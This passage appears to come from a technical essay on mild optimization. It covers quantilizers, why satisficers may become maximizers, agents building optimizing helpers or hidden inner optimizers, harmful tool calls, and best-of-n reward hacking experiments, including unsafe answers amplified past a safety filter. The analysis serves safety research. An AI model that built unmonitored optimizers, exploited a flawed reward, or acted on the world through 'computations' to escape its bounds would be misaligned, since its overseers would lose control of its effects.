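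Other readers objected that a satisficer already sure of meeting its target has no reason to change. They are right, and the title of the post is too strong. The argument shows that a satisficer is free to become a maximizer, and Sally's case shows that it sometimes has to. The inequality also leaves out the time that maximizing takes, and a maximizer that thinks for too long can do worse than a satisficer. But this is little protection, because the satisficer could install a maximizer that accounts for the time it spends thinking.

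The same freedom exists at the metalevel. Suppose an agent accepts any way of choosing computations that leads to good enough decisions. Always running the most valuable computation usually meets that standard, so the agent may adopt that method.

GreaterWrong calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer is consistent because it approves of its present way of choosing, but it also approves of many alternatives that a stable agent would reject.

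### Why a quantilizer might stay a quantilizer

According to GreaterWrong, a quantilizer would not rewrite itself as a maximizer or build a stronger optimizer as readily as a satisficer would. One reason is the density bound, which applies to "rewrite myself as a maximizer" as it does to any other plan. If that plan is rare enough in the base distribution, a quantilizer seldom carries it out. But if people hand the job to a powerful optimizer one time in 50, the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer does not limit how often it does the same.

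Besides, a bound on how often the agent rewrites itself gives it no reason to avoid doing so. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a forum post on agents that choose at random, begins with the standard argument that such an agent should want to stop choosing at random. A random mixture of options has the highest expected utility only if every option in the mixture does. The proof, in *Infrafunctions Proofs*, is that moving probability from a worse option to a better one raises the expected utility. If utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a 0.01-quantilizer averages 0.995 and would get about 1 by always choosing the best option.

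The post's answer is to change what the agent believes about its utility function. The agent considers a whole set of utility functions and judges each way of choosing by the worst function in the set. An infrafunction is a scoring rule of this kind. For a quantilizer, the set contains every utility function V that is close to the written function U on average under the base distribution:

Σ γ(a) · |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε

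The post credits Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy with the result that quantilizing is the best response to this belief. A version of the argument uses only the density ratio. Let P be a way of choosing with density ratio R. No plan is more than R times as likely under P as under γ, so the average error under P is at most R · ε. An adversary can reach this limit by putting all the error on the plan whose probability P has raised the most. The worst case is therefore

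E_P[U] − R · ε

For any given R, the quantilizer with q = 1/R has the highest expected U, so the best choice overall is a quantilizer.

If utilities are evenly spread, the worst case is 1 − q/2 − ε/q, which is highest when q = √(2ε). In the earlier example, where the top millionth of plans was overrated by 1,000, the average error is ε = 0.001. The agent then prefers q = 0.045, with a worst case of 0.955. If it became a maximizer and chose a plan with a base probability of one in a million, its worst case would be 1 − 1,000 = −999, so it has a reason to stay a quantilizer. The agent can also set q itself if it judges q by the worst case, whereas choosing q by estimated utility at the metalevel would push q towards zero.

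The post also proves that an agent can keep this attitude as it learns. After any series of events, the agent can update the infrafunction so that, judged from the start, optimizing the updated version does at least as well as optimizing anything else. The update depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. Suppose a painter doesn't know whether the owner cares about the finish or the price, and plans for the worse of the two. If the painter would produce a superb finish in dry weather, it can concentrate on the price when it rains. To decide what to do in the rain, the painter has to know its plans for dry weather, which is hard for an agent with limited time.

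### The objection that the bound does the work

A commenter on the post argues that the real difficulty is in the bound ε, and that if the bound holds, an ordinary quantilizer is already stable. A policy that builds an optimizer with terrible results must then have a very low base probability, because otherwise the average error would be larger than ε.

A numerical example supports the comment. Suppose one plan in 1,000 under the base distribution starts an optimizer that leaves true utility 1,000 below the estimate. The average error is then 1, not the assumed ε = 0.001. An agent that knew this would choose q = 1, which means imitating people, because any optimization would make its worst case worse. An agent that still believed ε was 0.001 would choose q = 0.045 and could start the harmful optimizer one time in 45.

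How hard the agent optimizes depends on the form of the bound as well as its size. The post shows that if the agent limits the average squared error instead, it optimizes more aggressively, and a plan's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. If the agent believes no single plan is off by more than ε, it maximizes, because the same worst-case loss applies to every plan.

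The commenter thinks a tight bound is hard to get because simple base distributions don't separate policies that create optimizers from those that don't, so policies that create optimizers may make up most of the top fraction. As a workaround, the commenter suggests drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and having the agent assume much worse outcomes beyond them. The commenter admits that this would give the agent an incentive to stop people from bringing about unfamiliar situations. The commenter also questions the theorem on learning, because keeping the same goal after every observation is not the same as never building an optimizer that lacks the safeguard.

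There is a good argument that a satisficer fails this check. A quantilizer that judges ways of choosing by the worst case provably passes it, given ε, but ε still has to be established for a real base distribution.

### Does a computation contain an optimizer of its own?

An agent forbidden to edit its own code can still build an optimizer somewhere else. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a satisficer can often meet its target most easily by building a maximizing helper that gathers resources. The helper may continue after the target is met. GreaterWrong compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI system to do the work, because that takes only limited effort.

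The parent agent's effort is a poor measure of the total optimization when it delegates to a subprocess. Suppose the agent may consider 100 plans from the base distribution, and one of them is "let the scheduling program plan the work." When the designer collected the records behind that distribution, the program compared 100 random drafts and returned the one with the best score. It now compares a million. A scoring error gives one disastrous schedule the highest score of all, and each random draft has a one in a billion chance of being that schedule. The old program returned it about one time in 10 million, and the new one returns it about one time in 1,000.

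The agent drew the same number of plans and made the same single call as before, and the plan's description and base probability haven't changed. But one of the plan's possible results is now 10,000 times as likely. The density bound doesn't cover this change because it compares the agent with people who carried out the plan using the old program.

If the subprocess only helps to rank the plans and a quantilizer then makes one fresh draw, the 1/q bound still holds, because it holds for any ranking. The limit fails when the subprocess writes part of the plan, predicts the random draw, or acts on its own.

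GreaterWrong proposes counting the optimizing power of such subprocesses towards the agent's total and rejecting plans whose total is too high. This covers both optimizers that the agent builds on purpose and "daemons", which arise as side effects inside the agent or in its environment. A subprocess that is itself mild could be acceptable.

The count is easy when the helper reports how many trusted drafts it compared, because the agent's density ratio can then be multiplied by the helper's, as with any other level. A trained network that searches internally reports no such number, and a helper may start further helpers. If nobody meant to build an optimizer, the designer has to notice it before counting anything. According to GreaterWrong, these phenomena are hard to produce in current machine learning systems or toy problems, so progress will probably come mainly from theory that assumes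 unlimited computing power. That seems too pessimistic about helpers that an agent starts openly, since a designer can log every program the agent calls, but it may well be right about hidden ones.

In a discussion of quantilizers, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a base distribution that favours actions with little impact. When asked what this offered over an ordinary learner with an impact penalty in its reward, he answered that a quantilizer is also mild inside the algorithm, which could prevent problems with inner optimizers. He added that he hadn't thought about it much further.

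Suppose a training process selects one program from a very large set, and the highest-scoring program contains a harmful optimizer. A maximizer will always pick that program, but a quantilizer will seldom pick a program containing a harmful optimizer if such programs are rare enough in the base distribution.

But very few randomly chosen programs are useful. *Recursive Quantilizers II* argues that harmful programs may outnumber good ones, because many coherent systems of values are possible and most of them are wrong. If one program in a billion is good enough, q has to be about one in a billion. If one in a million is harmful, the upper bound on the probability of harm is then 1,000, which rules nothing out. Turner's suggestion therefore merits further study, but the requirement to count optimization in subprocesses remains unmet.

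### Does thinking act on the world?

Models of metareasoning assume that computations have no effects outside the agent, but this is often untrue of software agents that use tools. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) draws on rational metareasoning for an agent that operates graphical interfaces, and puts tool requests and interface actions in a single set of operations. A tool request can both return information and change something. An agent that makes a test booking learns whether the paint shop has a free slot, but also takes the slot.

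A bound on the final plan doesn't cover such effects. Let c(a) be the harm done by plan a and h(t) the harm done by computation t. For a quantilizer,

E[total harm] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c] + E[Σ h(t)], summed over all computations t that the agent runs

The fraction q appears only in the first term. Suppose plans from the base distribution do $1 of harm on average and q = 0.01, so the first term is at most $1 / 0.01 = $100. Before choosing a plan, the agent runs 50 tests on the shop's live booking system, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of wiping records worth $100,000. The second term is 50 · 0.001 · $100,000 = $5,000. Raising q to 1 makes the agent's choice of plan as mild as possible, but the expected harm from the tests is still $5,000.

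A metalevel that runs the most valuable computation can pursue the goal through its tool calls, so the problem isn't limited to accidents. Suppose the agent can hire a guard for the car while "checking whether guards are available." Hiring the guard raises the probability of a pink car under every plan, and so raises the agent's expected utility after the call. The usual formula counts the whole increase as value of computation, although none of it comes from information. The metalevel therefore makes the call, and the quantilizer then picks an ordinary plan for a car that already has a guard.

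A designer can test whether a tool call does more than compute. If the agent's estimates are unbiased, a pure computation doesn't change its estimate of a fixed plan's value on average. A tool call that predictably raises that estimate is either changing the world or exploiting a bias, and the designer should want to know about both.

One repair is to count the expected harm of each computation against its value. The designer then has to list the possible harms, which quantilizing was supposed to make unnecessary. Another is to treat tool calls as actions and quantilize them too. Suppose that in every situation a trusted technician's next call would do at most 10 cents of harm on average. A 0.1-quantilizer based on the technician's calls then does at most $1 of expected harm per call, or $50 over 50 calls. This limit doesn't cover harm that only a particular combination of calls would cause.

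Running computations in isolation is the simplest repair, but it can also fail. Abram Demski of MIRI describes one way in *Learning Normativity* (2020). A system that learns by comparing hypotheses may have to run each of them, and a hypothesis can be a program that attacks the machine it runs on. Giving that program a very low probability doesn't help if the system runs it anyway. If the system tests 10,000 programs and gives the malicious one a weight of one in a billion, a single run may still be enough to compromise the machine.

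A bound on the final plan does not cover harm done by thinking. The designer still has to ensure that a given agent's thinking does no such harm, separately for every tool and for any untrusted code the agent runs.

### Learning what to trust, level by level

A quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution whether it chooses plans, programs or tool calls. In 2018 Demski proposed recursive quantilization for the case where the designer believes that a suitable distribution exists but doesn't know which one it is. The agent has to learn it. Learning is also a search, and a strong search can exploit errors in whatever it uses to score candidates, so Demski proposed to quantilize that search as well. This requires a base distribution over base distributions, and so on upwards:

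- At the object level, the agent quantilizes over plans.
- One level up, it quantilizes over distributions of plans, looking for one that contains only plans the utility function scores correctly.
- At the next level, it quantilizes over distributions of those distributions, looking for one whose members the learner below can judge correctly.

The agent starts with such broad assumptions that it hardly optimizes at all, and by default it asks people questions. To keep the levels manageable, it learns a single distribution for all of them, something like a human sense of which methods are legitimate. Demski called the idea fairly hopeless-looking but worth following up. His main worry was that people would struggle to give useful feedback even a few levels up, because they would have to judge a whole distribution from samples and check that its code doesn't optimize for a separate goal.

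This series has no top level, so *Learning Normativity* replaces it with a fixed point. Each candidate is a package with four parts: an answer to the actual task, a way of scoring candidates, a safe distribution over candidates, and a setting for how hard to optimize. The quantilizer takes the scoring method from one package, the safe distribution from a second and the setting from a third, and it returns a new package. Demski looks for a fixed point of this process, which is a distribution over packages that another round would leave unchanged. This single condition replaces infinitely many levels, as in Lipman's construction.

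Demski soon found a fault in this version. It judged the initial distributions only by their later consequences, which left them open to inner optimizers. In *Recursive Quantilizers II* the candidates are question-answering systems, and people can also give feedback on how a system reaches its answers. No system evaluates itself, because the scoring method and the safe distribution come from systems drawn independently. Nobody can compute the fixed point directly, so Demski suggests approaching it in rounds. After each round, a faster model learns to imitate the resulting distribution and supplies the systems for the next round. He expects this to converge if the imitation is perfect. But the process may also amplify early mistakes, and a system that has gone through several rounds with too little human feedback might dismiss later corrections as errors.

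Convergence wouldn't make the result safe, since the bound on risk gets worse with every round. In a comment on the post, Demski suggests repairs that would bring the series to an end. Each round would draw only systems close to the current one, so quantilizing would have to find an improvement instead of a good system from scratch. The process would stop when it could no longer safely rule out its current and past systems in favour of something better. He also considers requiring each round to halve the chance of catastrophe. If the first round's risk is one in 1,000, the total risk over all rounds would then stay below one in 500. But each system's risk estimate comes from its predecessors, so one bad estimate can make the later ones wrong. Demski says he hasn't worked out in detail how the risk accumulates.

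A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, replying to the post, doubted that an agent needs to learn at every level. The reviewer preferred an agent that falls back on a safe default policy outside a list of approved situations, which developers extend as they fix problems. Demski answered that the same problems have come back at each level so far, and that developers will eventually want to automate the move to the next level. He may be right about very capable systems. But the fixed list has an advantage for an agent that someone has to approve now, because people can inspect the list before the agent runs. Nobody has yet shown that the recursive process ends in a distribution worth trusting.

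## What experiments on language models show about longer reasoning and search

Researchers have trained language models to choose how much reasoning to write before they answer. They have also measured what happens when a program searches among a model's answers and selects more and more strongly for a flawed score. The worked examples and the conversions into density ratios are original unless a source is named.

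### Training a model to skip useless reasoning

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It often answers hard questions better if it first writes out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, but every token takes computation. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to write only as much of a chain as helps. Their reward for a chain z is

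ln P(y | x, z) − ln P(y | x) − γ · (number of tokens in z)

where x is the question, y is the correct answer and P is the model's own probability. The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability of the correct answer, and the last is the price of writing it. The reward is therefore the value of computation for a whole chain, worked out afterwards with the answer in hand. A model can't earn it by growing more confident in a wrong answer, as it could if the reward depended on its own estimate of success.

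The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes four chains for each training question.
2. The program scores each chain and subtracts the average score for that question.
3. It keeps the chains that score above average. It can also remove chains that lead to a wrong answer.
4. It trains a fresh copy of the original model on the chains it kept, and this copy writes the chains for the next round.

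De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds on questions about school science, common sense, arithmetic and logical deduction. They compared their method with STaR, an earlier method with a similar loop that keeps every chain leading to a correct answer, however long. The accuracies below are rescaled averages over the four kinds of question.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
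| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Prompting with examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Prompting with examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |

The new reward cut token use by 23% on the smaller model and 32% on the larger one, compared with STaR. The gains in accuracy over STaR are within the margin of error. On a harder test with questions from other fields, the larger model generated 28% fewer tokens with the new reward than with STaR. It scored 36.4%, compared with 40.2% with STaR, and this difference is also within the margin of error.

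A good metareasoner should shorten its reasoning most on easy questions. De Sabbata and colleagues counted a question as easy if the original model could answer it without a chain of thought. Trained with the new reward, the smaller model wrote half as many tokens on easy questions as on hard ones, compared with about two-thirds as many under STaR. But the larger model wrote 36% fewer tokens on easy questions under both methods. The new reward shortened its chains by 31% on both easy and hard questions, so it did not make that model any better at adjusting their length to the question's difficulty.

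De Sabbata and colleagues set γ, the penalty per token, to 0.1. Taken literally, a chain of 150 tokens is then worth writing only if it makes the correct answer about three million times as likely, which is impossible if the model already gives that answer a 10% chance. Training still works because the program compares chains only with each other, and one of four chains will still score above average even if the penalty exceeds the benefit for all of them. The model therefore learns which chains better balance benefit against length, but the training doesn't test whether it should have written a chain at all.

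### Later work on reasoning length

Developers have since trained models to write much longer chains, and saving tokens has become a research field. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a length penalty as a primary strategy for doing this. A fixed penalty is hard to tune, so *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) proposes one that rises while the model's accuracy is high and falls when accuracy drops. Too strong a penalty can also make chains collapse early in training. According to the survey, the Light-R1 system limits the reward for shortening to prevent this.

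Other methods differ in whether the user or the model sets the length of the reasoning. In *L1* (2025), the user states a length in the prompt and training teaches the model to keep to it. Its accuracy on mathematics was 20 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods for controlling length. In *LAPO* (2025), the model first learns which lengths tend to succeed, then learns to predict a suitable length for each problem. This saved up to 40.9% of the tokens on mathematics problems and raised accuracy by 2.3%. In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) trained a model that passes its internal state from step to step instead of writing its reasoning in words. This shortened its reasoning by 52% on school mathematics with no loss of accuracy, though they tested only one small model on one data set.

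*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, describes two methods that also address the choice that the 2024 loop left out. Thinkless trains a model to begin with a marker for either a short answer or a deliberate one. AdaptThink trains a model to skip reasoning on simple tasks, which improved speed and results on those tasks.

The savings from 2024 are within the range of these later ones, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and starting lengths differ. Rewarding good answers while penalizing length is now common. It's less clear that the reward has to be a value of computation. The 2024 experiments compared training on that reward with STaR, which doesn't penalize length, so they can't separate the benefit of the particular reward from the benefit of any reasonable length penalty.

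### Best-of-n sampling

The other group of experiments uses best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from a base model and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good an answer is. This is the simplest form of the cap on draws, in which the program always makes all n draws. By the bound on redraws, the program is at most n times as likely as the base model to give any particular answer.

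Researchers usually report a different measure, the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm that the information-cost rule charges for. Many papers took the divergence of best-of-n to be exactly

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) at n = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives two answers equally often. Best-of-100 returns the higher-scoring answer almost every time, but that only doubles its probability, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that the same one hardly ever comes up twice, as with long texts.

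A small divergence from the base model doesn't guarantee a small density ratio. Suppose a method follows the base model 99% of the time and otherwise returns one answer that the base model would give one time in a billion. Its divergence is only 0.15 nats, but it makes that answer ten million times as likely. A designer who worries about rare disasters therefore needs to limit the density ratio. In best-of-n sampling, the number of draws limits both the divergence and the density ratio.

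### Where true quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that optimizing hard against a reward model first raises true quality and then lowers it. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the turning point the hacking threshold. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They call this theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, although it also allows quality to keep rising as n grows.

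The peak can come early. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless and merely fool the reward model. The average quality of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) · 0.99^(n + 1)

Quality is 0.49 for a single draw and peaks at 0.81 with nine or ten draws. At 100 draws it falls to 0.36, which is worse than a single draw. If only one answer in 10,000 fools the reward model, quality peaks at 0.98 with about 100 draws. In general, the peak is at about 1/√ε draws, where ε is the fraction of answers that fool the reward model. So no single number of draws is safe for every reward model.

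In experiments too, the quality of the score matters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drew up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and scored them with four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the weakest reward model left accuracy 5.6% below the base model's. With the other three, accuracy was still 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% above the base model's after the longest search, though for some of them it may have been higher with fewer answers.

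In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found larger drops in accuracy with far fewer samples. They sampled up to 512 answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and compared accuracy at the best number of samples with accuracy at 512. They also tried lowering the scores of unusual answers.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
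| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model was so misleading that ignoring it gave the best results.

### Whether cautious selection prevents the fall

To measure how unusual an answer is, Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that the answer is unlike those typical ones, so they subtract the error from the reward model's score. This penalty reduces the fall in accuracy on GSM8K but doesn't eliminate it. Although they describe accuracy as rising steadily with n, in their table it ends 1.5 points below its peak.

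The penalty improves the scoring but does not make selection milder. The program still returns the highest-scoring of 512 answers, so the density ratio can still reach 512. A harmful answer that looks typical gets no penalty, so the search can favour it as strongly as before.

Soft best-of-n does weaken the selection. The program draws n answers and then picks one at random, with a probability proportional to exp(α · score). According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), this approaches the information-cost rule as n grows. If scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of

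n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−αR))

as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves. The expression itself is also a ceiling on the density ratio, because the program never picks a given draw with a probability above 1/(1 + (n − 1) · exp(−αR)), and there are n draws. With αR = 2, the ceiling is 6.9 for 100 draws and 7.4 for 10,000. The program can thus do a hundred times as much searching and select hardly any harder.

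*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* reports an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model in which quality fell at large n when the reward model was weak, and softening reduced the fall. Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Soft selection kept quality at its peak when they tuned α well, but if the score was misleading throughout, the best setting was α = 0, which amounts to following the base model. Their tuning algorithm needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known, and such a sample will seldom include the rare disasters that matter most to a safety designer.

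Huang and colleagues limit selection with a different rule, which gives an answer extra probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. The rule has the same form as the one recommended in the theory of infrafunctions for an agent that trusts its scores only up to an average squared error. A parameter β sets the strength, and the density ratio stays below about R/β however many answers the program draws. The information-cost rule with α = 1/β allows a ratio of up to exp(R/β), which is far larger when β is small. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a guaranteed ceiling of 100 on the density ratio, Huang and colleagues' rule reaches an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for the information-cost rule and 0.990 for a plain cap on draws.

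With the best β, this rule turned the loss of 5.6% on GSM8K into a gain of 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, it did about as well as best-of-n. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, quality can't fall below a certain level as the number of draws grows, though it can still decline towards that level if it starts higher.

### When the base model is already unsafe

All these methods start from the base distribution. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested what happens when that distribution contains unsafe answers that a safety filter misses. They gave 714 harmful or adversarial prompts to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and drew 256 answers to each. A filter removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model selected the highest-scoring answer from the rest. A separate classifier then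 checked whether the selected answer was unsafe.

With one reward model, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with a single draw to 13.4% with 256 draws. With another, it fell to 6.8%. Both models ranked the same filtered answers, so the difference came from where they placed the safe and unsafe ones. More search is dangerous when unsafe answers are overrepresented among the top-scoring ones, and it can help otherwise.

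Wachi and colleagues also tried a softened rule similar to that of Huang and colleagues. With the second reward model, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than plain best-of-n. A mild method should be expected to do this sometimes, because it stays close to the base distribution whether that distribution is better or worse than the alternative. Weaker selection limits how much the search can amplify the filter's mistakes, but it can't correct them.

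### Fewer tokens can mean stronger selection

A program limited to 5,000 tokens can write one long chain of reasoning and return its answer, or write 100 answers of 50 tokens each and return the best. Only the second option selects among answers. If training then halves the length of each answer, the program can write 200 answers within the same limit, which doubles the ceiling on the density ratio.

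The savings from the 2024 experiments would have this effect. The tokens needed for 100 chains of 215 tokens are enough for 147 chains of 146 tokens. A designer therefore can't conclude that a system has become milder just because its model uses fewer tokens per answer.

Training a model to write shorter chains also involves selection. The training loop of De Sabbata and colleagues keeps the best of four chains, which can make a particular chain up to four times as likely. If each new copy of the model imitated the kept chains perfectly, five rounds could raise the factor to 4⁵, or 1,024. Removing chains with wrong answers can raise it further. The finished model writes fewer tokens than the original, but considerable optimization has shaped how it thinks.

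A single long chain isn't always mild either, because a model can propose and compare many plans within it before answering. Someone counting draws from outside would record only one. Wachi and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover searches like this, in which earlier scores guide later proposals, and that such searches may amplify a filter's errors more strongly.

### Claims that remain untested

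The search experiments support the claim that optimizing harder against a flawed score can do harm, and that limiting selection can reduce the harm without limiting the number of draws. The training experiments support the claim that a model can learn to think less with little loss of accuracy. In the 2024 experiments, the model chose how long to reason and then gave a single answer. In the search experiments, the researchers varied n, the number of answers compared, but not how long the model reasoned. None of the experiments let a model decide how many answers to compare, so none tested whether a maximizing metalevel makes a mild agent optimize strongly again.

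The experiments also provide little evidence about rare disasters. In the study by Wachi and colleagues, 9.1% of single draws were already unsafe, so the density bound rules out nothing once n reaches 11, and the 13.4% they measured at n = 256 doesn't test it. The models that wrote the answers in the search experiments were also small, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. A more capable model may find flaws in a score that these models would never reach.

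Tool use is also an open problem. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest extending their reward to agents by subtracting a penalty for each tool call. This would discourage wasteful calls, but a call with a small penalty can still do a lot of damage.

A direct test of the metalevel seems feasible. Researchers could plant a flaw in a reward model so that it gives its highest score to a recognizable kind of bad answer, which the base model produces one time in 10,000. They could then train an agent to decide when to stop drawing answers, and vary the penalty per draw. If scores are evenly spread, the earlier calculation for an agent that sets its own aspiration level applies, and the rate of bad answers should rise from one in 2,000 to one in 20 as the penalty falls from 0.02 to 0.000002. With a fixed cap of ten draws, the rate should stay at or below one in 1,000 at every penalty. A few thousand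 decisions at each setting would be enough to distinguish the two designs.
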